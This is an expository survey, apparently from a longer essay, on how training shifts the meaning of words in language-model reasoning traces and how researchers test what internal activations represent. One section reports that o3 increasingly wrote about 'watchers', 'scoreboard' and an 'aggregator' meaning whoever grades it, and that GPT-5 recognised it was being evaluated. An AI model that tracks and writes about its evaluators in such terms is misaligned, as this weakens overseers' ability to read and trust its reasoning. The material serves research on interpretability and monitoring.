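A word's frequency doesn't show what it signals. To find out, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They let each checkpoint continue both versions and recorded whether "wait", or another revision word such as "hmm" or "actually", appeared within two sentences. The hit rate *H* is how often a word of this kind follows an error, and the false-alarm rate *F* is how often one follows correct steps. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a sensitivity *d′* and a criterion *c*:

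*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is 0 if the alarm sounds equally often with and without an error. A lower criterion means the alarm sounds more readily, whether or not there is an error.

A hypothetical checkpoint has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Since *z*(0.60) = 0.25 and *z*(0.10) = −1.28, *d′* is 1.53 and *c* is 0.51. If more training raises the rates to 0.85 and 0.25, *d′* rises to 1.71 and *c* falls to −0.18, so the alarm becomes more sensitive and more liberal.

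In this example, each "wait" has also become weaker evidence of an error. At first "wait" was six times as likely after an error as after correct steps, but now it is only 3.4 times as likely. If half of the solutions contain an error, the share of "wait"s that follow an error falls from 86% to 77%. A reader who learned what "wait" indicates from the earlier checkpoint would trust it too much in the later one.

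For "wait" alone in OLMo-3, the hit rate rose from 47.1% to 73.7% and the false-alarm rate from 19.9% to 25.4%. Sensitivity rose from 0.77 to 1.29, and the criterion fell from 0.46 to 0.01. The ratio of hits to false alarms rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.9, so each "wait" became somewhat better evidence of an error. The absence of "wait" became much better evidence that there was no error, because the share of errors without a "wait" fell from 52.9% to 26.3%.

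This result contradicts Kou and colleagues' prediction of bleaching, with more false alarms and no gain in sensitivity. Of their six preregistered hypotheses, three failed, one was inconclusive and they didn't test the other two. They therefore treat grammaticalization as a source of useful measurements and don't claim that reinforcement learning is a case of it. Revision words also didn't change in the same way in a larger OLMo model that had been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. Their criterion rose slightly, from −0.20 to −0.05, and their sensitivity fell from 0.97 to 0.86.

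These tests show that "wait" carries information about errors, but not that it affects what the model does next. The model may have become better at detecting errors while the word kept its meaning. To test whether the word has an effect, Kou and colleagues inserted different openers after correct steps and used another language model to judge whether the continuation revised the step.

| Inserted opener | Revisions by the base model | Revisions by the final model |
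|---|---|---|
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |

Taken at face value, this result passes the synonym test, since "Hold on" has about the same effect as "Wait" and the neutral "Next" doesn't. The judge also detected a large effect in a Qwen base model that never writes "wait", which suggests that a model can respond to the word because of what it learned from ordinary English. But the judge was unreliable. In a blind check of 40 continuations, it detected only about 27% of the revisions that human annotators found. An automatic measure that didn't use the judge also failed its check, so Kou and colleagues call the insertion test inconclusive. The test would be worth repeating with human labels for all the continuations.

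Results from other models are further reason not to treat "wait" as a fixed signal. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to start a new paragraph of its trace with particular words. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's traces, the average probability for "Wait" was 25.75% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.40% in those that ended in a right one. Hard problems could easily produce both the word and the mistakes, so this doesn't show that the word leads to mistakes.

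The words associated with wrong answers depended on the training recipe. Starting a paragraph with "The" was associated with right answers in that model but with wrong ones in QwQ-32B, which has the same base model. Three models of different sizes, all trained on R1's traces, produced almost the same lists of words.

Hwang and colleagues also separate two uses of "wait". During a trace, the probability the model gives the correct answer often jumps. The model usually uses "wait" before the jump to reconsider its approach, and after the jump to re-check an answer it has already settled on. Training could therefore change what "wait" indicates on average by changing the proportion of each use, even if the uses themselves stayed the same.

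### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood"

Training can also change what a word refers to. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of how o3's use of four words, "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", changed during part of its reinforcement learning. The researchers used five test scenarios and sorted each use by whether the word referred to something inside or outside the scenario. In a scenario where the model plays a game, "scoreboard" might refer to the players' points or to whatever grades the model. At first o3 rarely used these words. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario.

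A word can refer to something new without changing its meaning, as "tomorrow" does every day, so what OpenAI describes as a change in the words' meanings may only be a change in what they refer to. If o3 began to write more about whoever might be checking its work, "watchers" would refer to those people more often while still meaning people who watch. The case for a new meaning is better for "aggregator", since few English speakers would use that word for a hidden grader. Replacing "aggregator" with "grader" in traces from early and late checkpoints would test this. If "aggregator" had come to mean a hidden grader, the swap should make little difference late in training and a larger one early on.

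These shifts are hard to spot. Comparing word frequencies picked out "disclaim" and "illusions", but OpenAI's researchers found the uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" only through extensive manual reading. A trace that looks like normal English could therefore contain several words that no longer refer to what they usually do.

When METR tested GPT-5, it noted that the model sometimes correctly identified that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI replies that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluations. In the five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI" and usually had some connection to deception, evaluation or alignment.

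On the causal-historical account, "Redwood" should refer to Redwood Research for the same reason that Lucy's "Peano" refers to Peano, and the model has a false belief about who wrote the test. But names can turn into general terms, as when people "hoover" with a vacuum cleaner made by another company. A researcher could tell the model that Apollo Research wrote the test and see whether the model still calls it a Redwood test. If it does, while accepting that Apollo wrote the test, the model is probably using "Redwood" as a general term.

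### Drift as a distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, propose a measure for a model's whole language instead of single words. Koller is also one of the two linguists behind the octopus argument. Let *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the probability that human language gives to a reasoning trace *z* and an answer *y* after a prompt *x*, and let π(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the model's probability for the same pair. The model's language drift is

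LD(π) = E*ₓ* [ Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ln( *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*) ) ],

where the sum covers all pairs of traces and answers, and E*ₓ* is the average over prompts that people would write. The quantity in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Andreas and colleagues used to compare listeners' beliefs. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Nobody can calculate a real model's drift because nobody knows *P*, but the definition makes it possible to prove things about drift.

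Suppose a problem has only two possible traces, "3 notebooks at $4 each cost $12" and "notebook total = 12", and both always lead to the right answer. Suppose also that people write the longer one 90% of the time.

| | Probability of the longer trace | Probability of the shorter trace | Drift in nats | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| One model | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.82 | 1 |
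| A more extreme model | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 7.96 | 1 |

For the model in the middle row, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) = 3.82 nats. Each further hundredfold cut in the longer trace's probability adds about 4.14 nats without changing the reward, so the divergence has no upper limit.

Both traces are clear and mean much the same, so a large drift doesn't imply that a model has become hard to understand or that its words have changed their meanings. Drift is large mainly when a model no longer writes what people write. A model that wrote exactly like people half the time and gibberish the other half would have a drift of only about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that produced the same text as people with the same probabilities would have no drift, however differently it used the words in its computation.

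In their first theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. They treat any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls as a training run. Their proof gradually mixes the starting model with an imaginary one that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, then the best answer. As the imaginary model's share grows, the expected reward doesn't fall and the drift increases without limit. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that this shows that the reward permits drift, not that training will produce it. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The theorem also leaves out the penalty that some training recipes apply when a model moves away from its starting point.

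Under the second theorem, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, does impose a limit. The theorem defines a fine-tuning run as a sequence of models in which the cross-entropy never rises. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln π over the example texts, where π is the probability the model gives each text, so it is very large when the model gives a common example almost no probability. If the examples contain the two notebook traces in human proportions, a model that matches them has a cross-entropy of 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 0.01 for the more common trace and 0.99 for the other would raise it to 4.15, which the definition does not allow.

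The limit may still be high, because it depends on the starting model and on how closely the examples resemble ordinary human language. Fine-tuning on traces full of "marinade" would teach a model to write "marinade". The theorem limits how far imitation can take a model from human language, but it doesn't limit how often imitation changes a model's vocabulary. It is therefore consistent with the history of "wait", a word that fine-tuning introduced and reinforcement learning rarely did.

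### Can other models follow the trace?

Sullivan and Koller expected drift to appear mainly when a task is new to the model, because a model that has to discover new behaviour may also discover new ways of writing. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five RLVR runs and five fine-tuning runs per model. They used legibility as a proxy for drift, and measured it by having three other language models read part of a trace, without the question, and guess which answer it would reach. In a second test, the readers were the other runs of the same model with the same training method.

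| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's accuracy, counting its first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models, RLVR minus fine-tuning | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, RLVR minus fine-tuning | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

Each legibility figure is the area under a curve that runs from none of the trace to 90% of it, and a negative figure means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow. The Llama and Gemma traces became less legible after RLVR, even when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, but the Qwen traces didn't. The base Qwen model could already solve many of the problems but kept inventing further questions afterward, so much of what it learned from RLVR was to stop after answering. This fits the idea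 that learning new tasks causes drift, but with only three models, something else about Qwen could also explain the difference.

The Llama and Gemma runs were also worse than their fine-tuned counterparts at interpreting each other's traces. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, so a model might interpret another's reasoning poorly even if both have the same origin and training data.

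The example traces that Sullivan and Koller print are stilted but easy to read. After RLVR, a Llama model starts a problem about DVD sales with "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8" and then repeats most of the facts in the question before it calculates the total. This order may explain part of the difference in legibility, since someone who has read half of such a trace has seen less of the calculation. Sullivan and Koller say that the drift in these models is much milder than in the worst traces from much larger models.

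### Right answers after wrong traces

According to the third theorem, any limit on drift can be raised enough to allow a higher expected reward. This is because the highest reward requires a model to give the best answer every time, while Sullivan and Koller assume that people give every possible answer at least some probability. They conclude that keeping a model's language close to human usage during RLVR may reduce its performance.

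That conclusion goes beyond what the theorem proves, because the extra drift can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whichever trace they write. A model that writes the same traces with the same probabilities but answers correctly 99% of the time has a drift of 0.14 nats, which rises to 0.60 nats if it answers correctly 99.99% of the time. The theorem also doesn't show how much reward would be lost under a given limit. The loss could be very little in practice, and the experiments didn't test this.

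Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can be entirely in the answers, but argue that this still amounts to a change in language. They imagine a task so hard that people mostly write wrong traces and wrong answers. If a model learned to give right answers while still writing the same wrong traces, they say, its interpretation of the traces must have drifted far from their original meaning.

But the answer might not depend on the trace at all. The maze models trained on swapped traces found correct paths after traces about other mazes, and it would be odd to say those traces had come to describe the right maze. A model can also use most of a trace but ignore the faulty part, as the model that multiplied 7967 by 1000 seems to have done. So a right answer after a wrong trace is evidence of a changed meaning only if the answer depends on the part of the trace that looks wrong.

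Sullivan and Koller tested whether their models' traces affected the answers in general. They replaced each trace with one of similar length from a different question and measured the probability of the original answer. It fell by an average of 0.69 in one Llama run with RLVR and by 0.34 in one Gemma run, so the traces did affect those models' answers. But the test didn't separate out the wrong traces that precede right answers. Replacing the traces also changed both the words and the numbers, so the answers may have depended only on the numbers.

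One of their Gemma examples would suit a more precise test. Lily made 50 friends, Amy made 20 more than Lily, and the task is to find how many they have together. After RLVR, the model correctly calculates that Amy has 70. It then writes "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100 friends" and adds 20 to get the right answer, 120. The line about Lily is false in ordinary English, but 100 is a sensible subtotal because it leaves out only Amy's extra 20.

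"Lily's total friends" may have come to mean the subtotal of 100 for the model, or the phrase may have no effect and only the number matters. If the model uses the number, changing 100 to 110 should produce 130. Replacing the phrase with "the two fifties together", and then with an unrelated phrase, would show whether the words also matter. If they do, the next step would be to look for similar phrases in other problems, since a new meaning should lead the model to label the same kind of subtotal there too.

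## When does an internal activation represent something?

Readers can make a first guess at what a reasoning trace means because its words look like English, but they can't do this with an activation. In gpt-oss-120b, the activation at "cabinet" is a vector of 2,880 numbers in each layer, and nobody can tell from looking at them that the phrase is about several keys. The claim that the vector represents the subject as plural must therefore rest on experiments and on a view of what it takes for numbers to represent anything.

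Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal item that takes part in the computation, from its content, which is what the item stands for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers often use one word for both. For example, "feature" sometimes means a direction in the activations and sometimes what that direction stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Machine learning researchers also tend to call every activation a "representation", whether or not it represents anything.

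### What a successful probe shows

To train a probe to classify subjects as singular or plural, a researcher runs a model on many sentences of both kinds and saves the activation **h** at one layer and position. She then adjusts a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* until

P(plural | **h**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

is high for the plural subjects and low for the singular ones. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activation carries information about number, much as a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a paper from 2024, connects probes in this way with a long philosophical tradition that explains representation through information.

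A model can carry information that it never uses, though. Imagine a tiny network that chooses between "is" and "are". Its middle layer has two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and both are 1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it's singular. The output depends only on the first:

P("are") = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*h*₁)).

The table shows what happens with a plural subject when a researcher changes one of the numbers.

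| Change | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Probability of "are" | Probe on *h*₁ | Probe on *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | Plural | Plural |
| Reverse *h*₂ | 1 | −1 | 0.88 | Plural | Singular |
| Reverse *h*₁ | −1 | 1 | 0.12 | Singular | Plural |
| Set *h*₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | Undecided | Plural |

Without interventions, a probe on either number is right every time, so probing can't distinguish the two copies. Intervening on them shows that only *h*₁ affects the verb.

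A researcher who had found only *h*₂ could still reverse it, see no effect and wrongly conclude that the network does not use grammatical number. The network does use it, but from a different copy than the one she changed.

Probing results also depend on the probe. According to *DirectProbe* (2021), the choice of classifier, its initial weights and its training method all affect how good an activation appears to be. A powerful probe may even compute something that researchers then credit to the model. For example, the input vector for "keys" identifies the word, so a probe with enough capacity could detect plurals by memorizing a list of plural nouns, before the model has computed anything. Testing the probe on nouns absent from its training data helps rule this out.

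### Three conditions and their experiments

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns common ground among philosophers of cognitive science into something researchers can test. She divides a model at the activation under study. The upstream part turns an input *s* into an activation *h*(*s*), and the downstream part turns *h*(*s*) into an output. A task *D* is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The pattern of activations across the whole task represents a property *Z* if it meets three conditions:

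1. Information: the pattern bears information about *Z*.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: for some input in the task, the activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z*.

Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation, and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

A probe that succeeds on new inputs is evidence for the first condition. To test the second, a researcher has to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse at the task. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment by Karim Lasri and colleagues, in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations directly impaired its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects.

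It is hard to erase one piece of information without erasing others. Suppose that most sentences with plural subjects in the researcher's sample also have a plural noun just before the verb. Removing whatever a probe uses to detect a plural subject could then also remove information about that noun, and either loss might explain the errors. One popular method repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it uses. As Williams and colleagues report, Harding argues that this method can't distinguish the content a researcher means to erase from confounding content.

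The same gap between information and use appeared in work on lie detection. In 2023, two groups trained probes to detect whether a statement was true, and one of them described this as extracting a model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly to new data. They also argued that a state that carries information isn't a belief unless it causes behaviour that suits its content. In response, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new datasets and intervened on the states they had found to check whether those states affected the model's outputs.

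To test the third condition, a researcher starts from a mistake the model makes. Harding imagines that a language model called BERT has been trained to judge grammar and rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". The model may have mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, the researcher would apply a part-of-speech probe to the activation. If the probe outputs "verb", she would change the activation until the probe outputs "noun", leaving everything else in it alone. If the model then accepts the sentence, a false internal state probably caused the error. If not, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

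*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation doesn't need the third condition, the possibility of error, because neither representing nor misrepresenting explains anything on its own. It also objects to tying representation to one task, because the resulting claims are less general. If a model used the same state to complete a sentence and to translate it, Harding's conditions would apply to each task separately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) uses similar criteria for beliefs, adds requirements of coherence and uniformity, and calls Harding's third condition redundant for its purposes.

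The condition may well add little in the laboratory, because anyone who can reverse *h*₁ in the tiny network can give it the value for "singular" when the subject is plural. But calling that value wrong assumes that there is a right one. Someone could also compare the reversed value to a short circuit that rings a doorbell when nobody is at the door, which is a malfunction but not a false claim about a visitor.

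In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state stood for whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and would never be mistaken. To count the response to a bee as an error, a theory has to explain why the state is supposed to respond to flies. Probes and interventions can find the state and its effects, but they can't show what it is supposed to respond to.

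### Swapping states between two inputs

Most accounts of what an internal state represents predict that changing the state will have some effect, so finding an effect doesn't favour one account over another. Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, requires a more exact match between what happens inside a network and a simpler, high-level description of it.

Suppose a model adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. A researcher thinks it adds *x* and *y* first, stores the subtotal and then adds *z*. She also thinks a particular activation holds the subtotal. To test this, she runs the model on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 6 + 5, then repeats the first run with that activation replaced by its value from the second. If she's right, the model should answer 13, because the subtotal is now 10 and *z* is still 3.

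| What the activation holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The subtotal *x* + *y* | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Only *x* | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Only *y* | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| The final total | 15 |
| Nothing the model uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

Each account predicts a different answer. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and count how often the model's output matches the high-level description. The method resembles Zhu and colleagues' experiment with altered carries. Its advantage is that the inserted activation comes from a real run of the model, so it's less likely than an invented value to disturb the network by being unfamiliar.

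The high-level variable may correspond to a whole activation, one direction in it, or a more complicated combination of its numbers, and researchers usually search for the best candidate. A search with too much freedom has the same problem as a probe with too much capacity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there are no limits on how states are matched to variables. They obtained perfect matching scores on a language task even for randomly initialised models that couldn't do the task. A successful swap is therefore informative only if the rule for locating the variable is simple compared with the account it supports.

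### A board that the model never sees

Board games are useful for these tests because their rules provide a clear high-level description. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It received only the names of the squares, without a picture of the board, the colours or the rules. When the model was trained on computer-generated games, its most probable next move was illegal about 0.01% of the time.

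Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, but did badly on an untrained copy of the network. The probes therefore couldn't compute the board from the list of moves without using what the model had learned.

They then changed the activations until the probe read a different disc on one square. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, which a memorised list of games wouldn't explain. By Harding's standards, the probe was evidence that the activations carry information about the board, and the intervention was evidence that the model uses it.

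Later in 2023, Neel Nanda found that a linear probe works after all if its labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. A simplified calculation shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if it's Black's turn and −1 if it's White's. If the activation contains *m* and *t* as separate numbers, a linear probe for colour has to compute a score

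*am* + *bt* + *c*

that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are both 1 or both −1. The scores in those two cases are *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which add up to 2*c*, so *c* has to be positive. The two cases for a white disc also add up to 2*c*, so *c* has to be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both requirements. A probe with an extra layer can combine *m* with *t*, and would then be doing part of the translation from ownership to colour itself.

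"Mine" and "yours" also suit the model's task better than "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both players, and the rule "trap a line of your opponent's discs" covers both, while rules written in terms of black and white would need a separate version for each color.

The first intervention worked even though its labels were not the simplest ones, so a successful intervention may not settle what an activation represents. Within a single position, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so both descriptions predict the same new moves. Swapping a state between positions could show which description is right. Suppose a researcher copies the state for a black disc from a game where it's Black's turn into one where it's White's. If the state means "black", the disc should now belong to White's opponent. If it means "mine", the disc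 should belong to White, and a different set of moves will be legal.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different kinds on Othello. They found that the models learned very similar features of the board, which suggests that the original Othello result wasn't specific to one small network.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They further trained models of Othello moves to output the board. When the reconstructed board was wrong, it often still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the models tracked distinctions that affect the next move better than they tracked the full board. It doesn't contradict the probing results, since a model may not rely on a property when learning something new, even if a probe can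 read that property from its activations. But it leaves at least two candidates for what some of these states represent: the discs on the board and the currently legal moves.

### From vectors to the world

Claiming that an activation is about dogs or uranium goes further than claiming that it represents subject-verb agreement, which is a fact about language, or Othello, which is a small world with fixed rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from an older puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each unfamiliar word leads only to more unfamiliar words. Language models compute with vectors where older AI systems used symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same difficulty arises, because one vector seems to lead only to other vectors.

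They complain that people use "grounding" for at least five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and perceptions or movements | "Football" and the experience of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
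| Communicative | What two speakers take each other to have said | Asking someone to rephrase an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A medical program that looks up symptoms in a list of rules |

In their view, only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding connect a representation to something that also needs content, such as another word, a perception or a database entry. They allow that words like "and" may be an exception, since relations to other expressions may give these words all their meaning.

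In a thought experiment meant to show that perception isn't enough, a brain implant records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But it would learn only from recordings, just as a language model learns only from text. If the recordings can make the network's states be about footballs, that must be because the recordings came from people's interactions with footballs, and text about footballs has a similar history.

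They propose that an internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions. The first is a causal link through which the state carries information about the thing. This link can run through what other people have said and written, as it does when a name is passed from speaker to speaker. Most people come to have thoughts about enriched uranium in this way.

The second condition is a history of selection. Certain neurons in the brain's visual system respond to edges, and evolution kept them because this was useful. They therefore have the function of detecting edges, and one that fires when there's no edge has made an error. Selection thus supplies the standard that was missing in the frog case. It also distinguishes the two copies in the tiny network. Training would correct *h*₁ whenever it led to a wrong verb, but *h*₂ never affects the verb, so training wouldn't select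 for it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can have the function of tracking the world, even though next-token prediction seems to give them only the function of tracking text. They distinguish the model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from any ultimate function it serves by doing so. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. People usually rank truthful answers higher, and whether an answer is true depends on the world, so training is more likely to preserve states that help the model give true answers. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that in a game like Othello, learning to predict moves can be enough to give states the function of tracking the board, because tracking it is the most efficient way to predict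 moves.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) keeps the two conditions and still holds that language models can meet both without images or a body. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that, on this account, direct contact with the world is unnecessary, but relations between words alone are not enough.

One objection to the appeal to human feedback is that raters reward answers they believe. If most of them thought that Peano had proved arithmetic incomplete, training would favour states that produced this mistake, so the states may only have the function of tracking what raters will accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a detector can have a function and still often be wrong, as when prey animals flee from predators that aren't there, but this doesn't show which function training on ratings gives a state. "True" and "acceptable to raters" are related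 much as "fly" and "fly or bee" are, and the rankings could favour one over the other only in cases where raters would reject a true answer or accept a false one.

The account also has an odd consequence for models that process images. According to the 2023 version, CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions, fails to achieve referential grounding because nothing in its training provides a function that involves the world. On the same account, a chatbot trained only on text and human feedback may succeed. But dogs cause the photographs of dogs in CLIP's training, and CLIP makes an error if it matches such a photograph with a caption about a cat. It isn't clear why this standard involves the world less than a rater's opinion does.

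Even if training can select states for the right reason, we still need evidence that it selected a particular state for that reason. Checkpoints saved during training would help. If fine-tuning on factual accuracy made a state track some fact more reliably, and interventions showed that the model used the state to answer questions about that fact, that would be fairly good evidence that the state meets both conditions.

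### Maps that fit too easily

A rival answer is that activations might represent things partly by sharing their structure, just as a map of Paris can be about Paris partly because the distances on the map match the distances in the city. Williams and colleagues describe this as an alternative to theories that rely on information. One advantage is that researchers can measure the match directly.

There is much evidence for such matches. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study in which researchers recovered the coordinates of cities, and whether two countries share a border, from language models' activations. The results were better than chance for every model and better still for larger ones. In a 2022 study, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, and it produced good codes for other colours. It could also learn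 words for directions on a small grid of text characters, even when the researchers rotated the grid.

Structural matches are too easy to find. Suppose we label any three activations "Lisbon", "Madrid" and "Rome", and say that one is related to another whenever its city lies farther west. The activations then match the map perfectly, but only because we defined the relation that way. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection to structural theories in 1928, and Sutter and colleagues' result about causal abstraction has a similar implication.

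Defenders of structural theories avoid this by counting only relations that the system uses. A researcher could move the vector for Madrid towards the one for Rome and ask the model how long the flight between them takes. If the model gives a shorter time, it uses the distance between the vectors. If only the probe's coordinates change, the researcher has found a map that the model doesn't use. This requirement applies Harding's condition of use to a relation between states instead of a single state.

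Use still doesn't determine which of two worlds with the same structure is represented, as with the two villages that swap "left" and "right". The rotated grid shows how something outside the structure can determine this. GPT-3 may already have had a system of related directions, but the examples in the prompt determined which way each word pointed. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore accept that structure partly determines content, and think the rest has to come from causes and history.

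### Who supplies the content?

Sceptics object that people supply the content at every stage. Researchers choose the labels "singular" and "plural", train the probe on them and then describe the activation in the same words. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, extends the objection to a model's whole history. He argues that people write the training text, set the targets and interpret the outputs, so meaning always comes from outside the model. A thermometer's reading correlates with temperature without the thermometer understanding it, and making the causal chain more complicated doesn't change that.

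Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters for language models, but thinks the problem is unsolved. Probes and interventions don't obviously solve it, because they show how an internal state relates to inputs and outputs that are also text.

Researchers choose which labels to test, but how well those labels fit depends on the network's activations. Li and colleagues looked for "black" and "white", but "mine" and "yours" turned out to be easier to read off with a simple probe. If the labels were only a projection, neither pair should have been easier to read. A sceptic can accept this and still say that the experiments discovered a causal structure that people find convenient to describe as a board. The remaining disagreement is about whether a causal structure with the right history is enough for content, and no further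 intervention on Othello-GPT would resolve it.

Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how the theory would apply to an ordinary industrial controller, such as one that keeps a boiler at a set temperature. Engineers adjust its internal states so that they guide successful behaviour, which sounds very much like a history of selection. A defender could accept that the controller has a state that represents temperature and can get it wrong when a sensor fails. They needn't say the controller understands temperature, since neurons that detect edges don't understand edges, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a system with representations understands anything. But the more devices the theory includes, the less we learn from it about language models in particular, and it would be of little help to someone who wanted to know whether a chatbot knows what "uranium" means.

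In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière worry that if a model's states have contents, these may not correspond to human concepts, because the model's training rewards different things from human life. Nanda easily recognised "mine" and "yours" once he had tried them. But a state might track a property that helps with prediction and has no word in any language. A probe trained on human labels could still match that state well enough to mislead researchers about what it represents.

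## Does a feature's label state its meaning or its role?

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has already thought of, as when Li and colleagues looked for "black" and "white" discs in Othello-GPT. A sparse autoencoder first splits activations into thousands of features without using any labels, and another language model then writes a short description of each one, such as "birdwatching" or "references to political events". The usual descriptions cover only which texts make a feature active, which is half of its role, although it's natural to read them as the feature's meaning.

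### How an autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations, leaving that model unchanged. It encodes an activation **h** as a longer list of numbers *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, one for each of its *k* features, and then decodes this list to rebuild the activation:

**f** = ReLU(**Wh** + **b**)

**ĥ** = *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₖ**d**ₖ + **c**

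The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0, so each feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Each **d** is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature, usually with a length of 1. Training adjusts the directions, the table of weights **W** and the constants **b** and **c** to make this sum small:

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₖ)

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The right-hand term is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most features at 0. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once.

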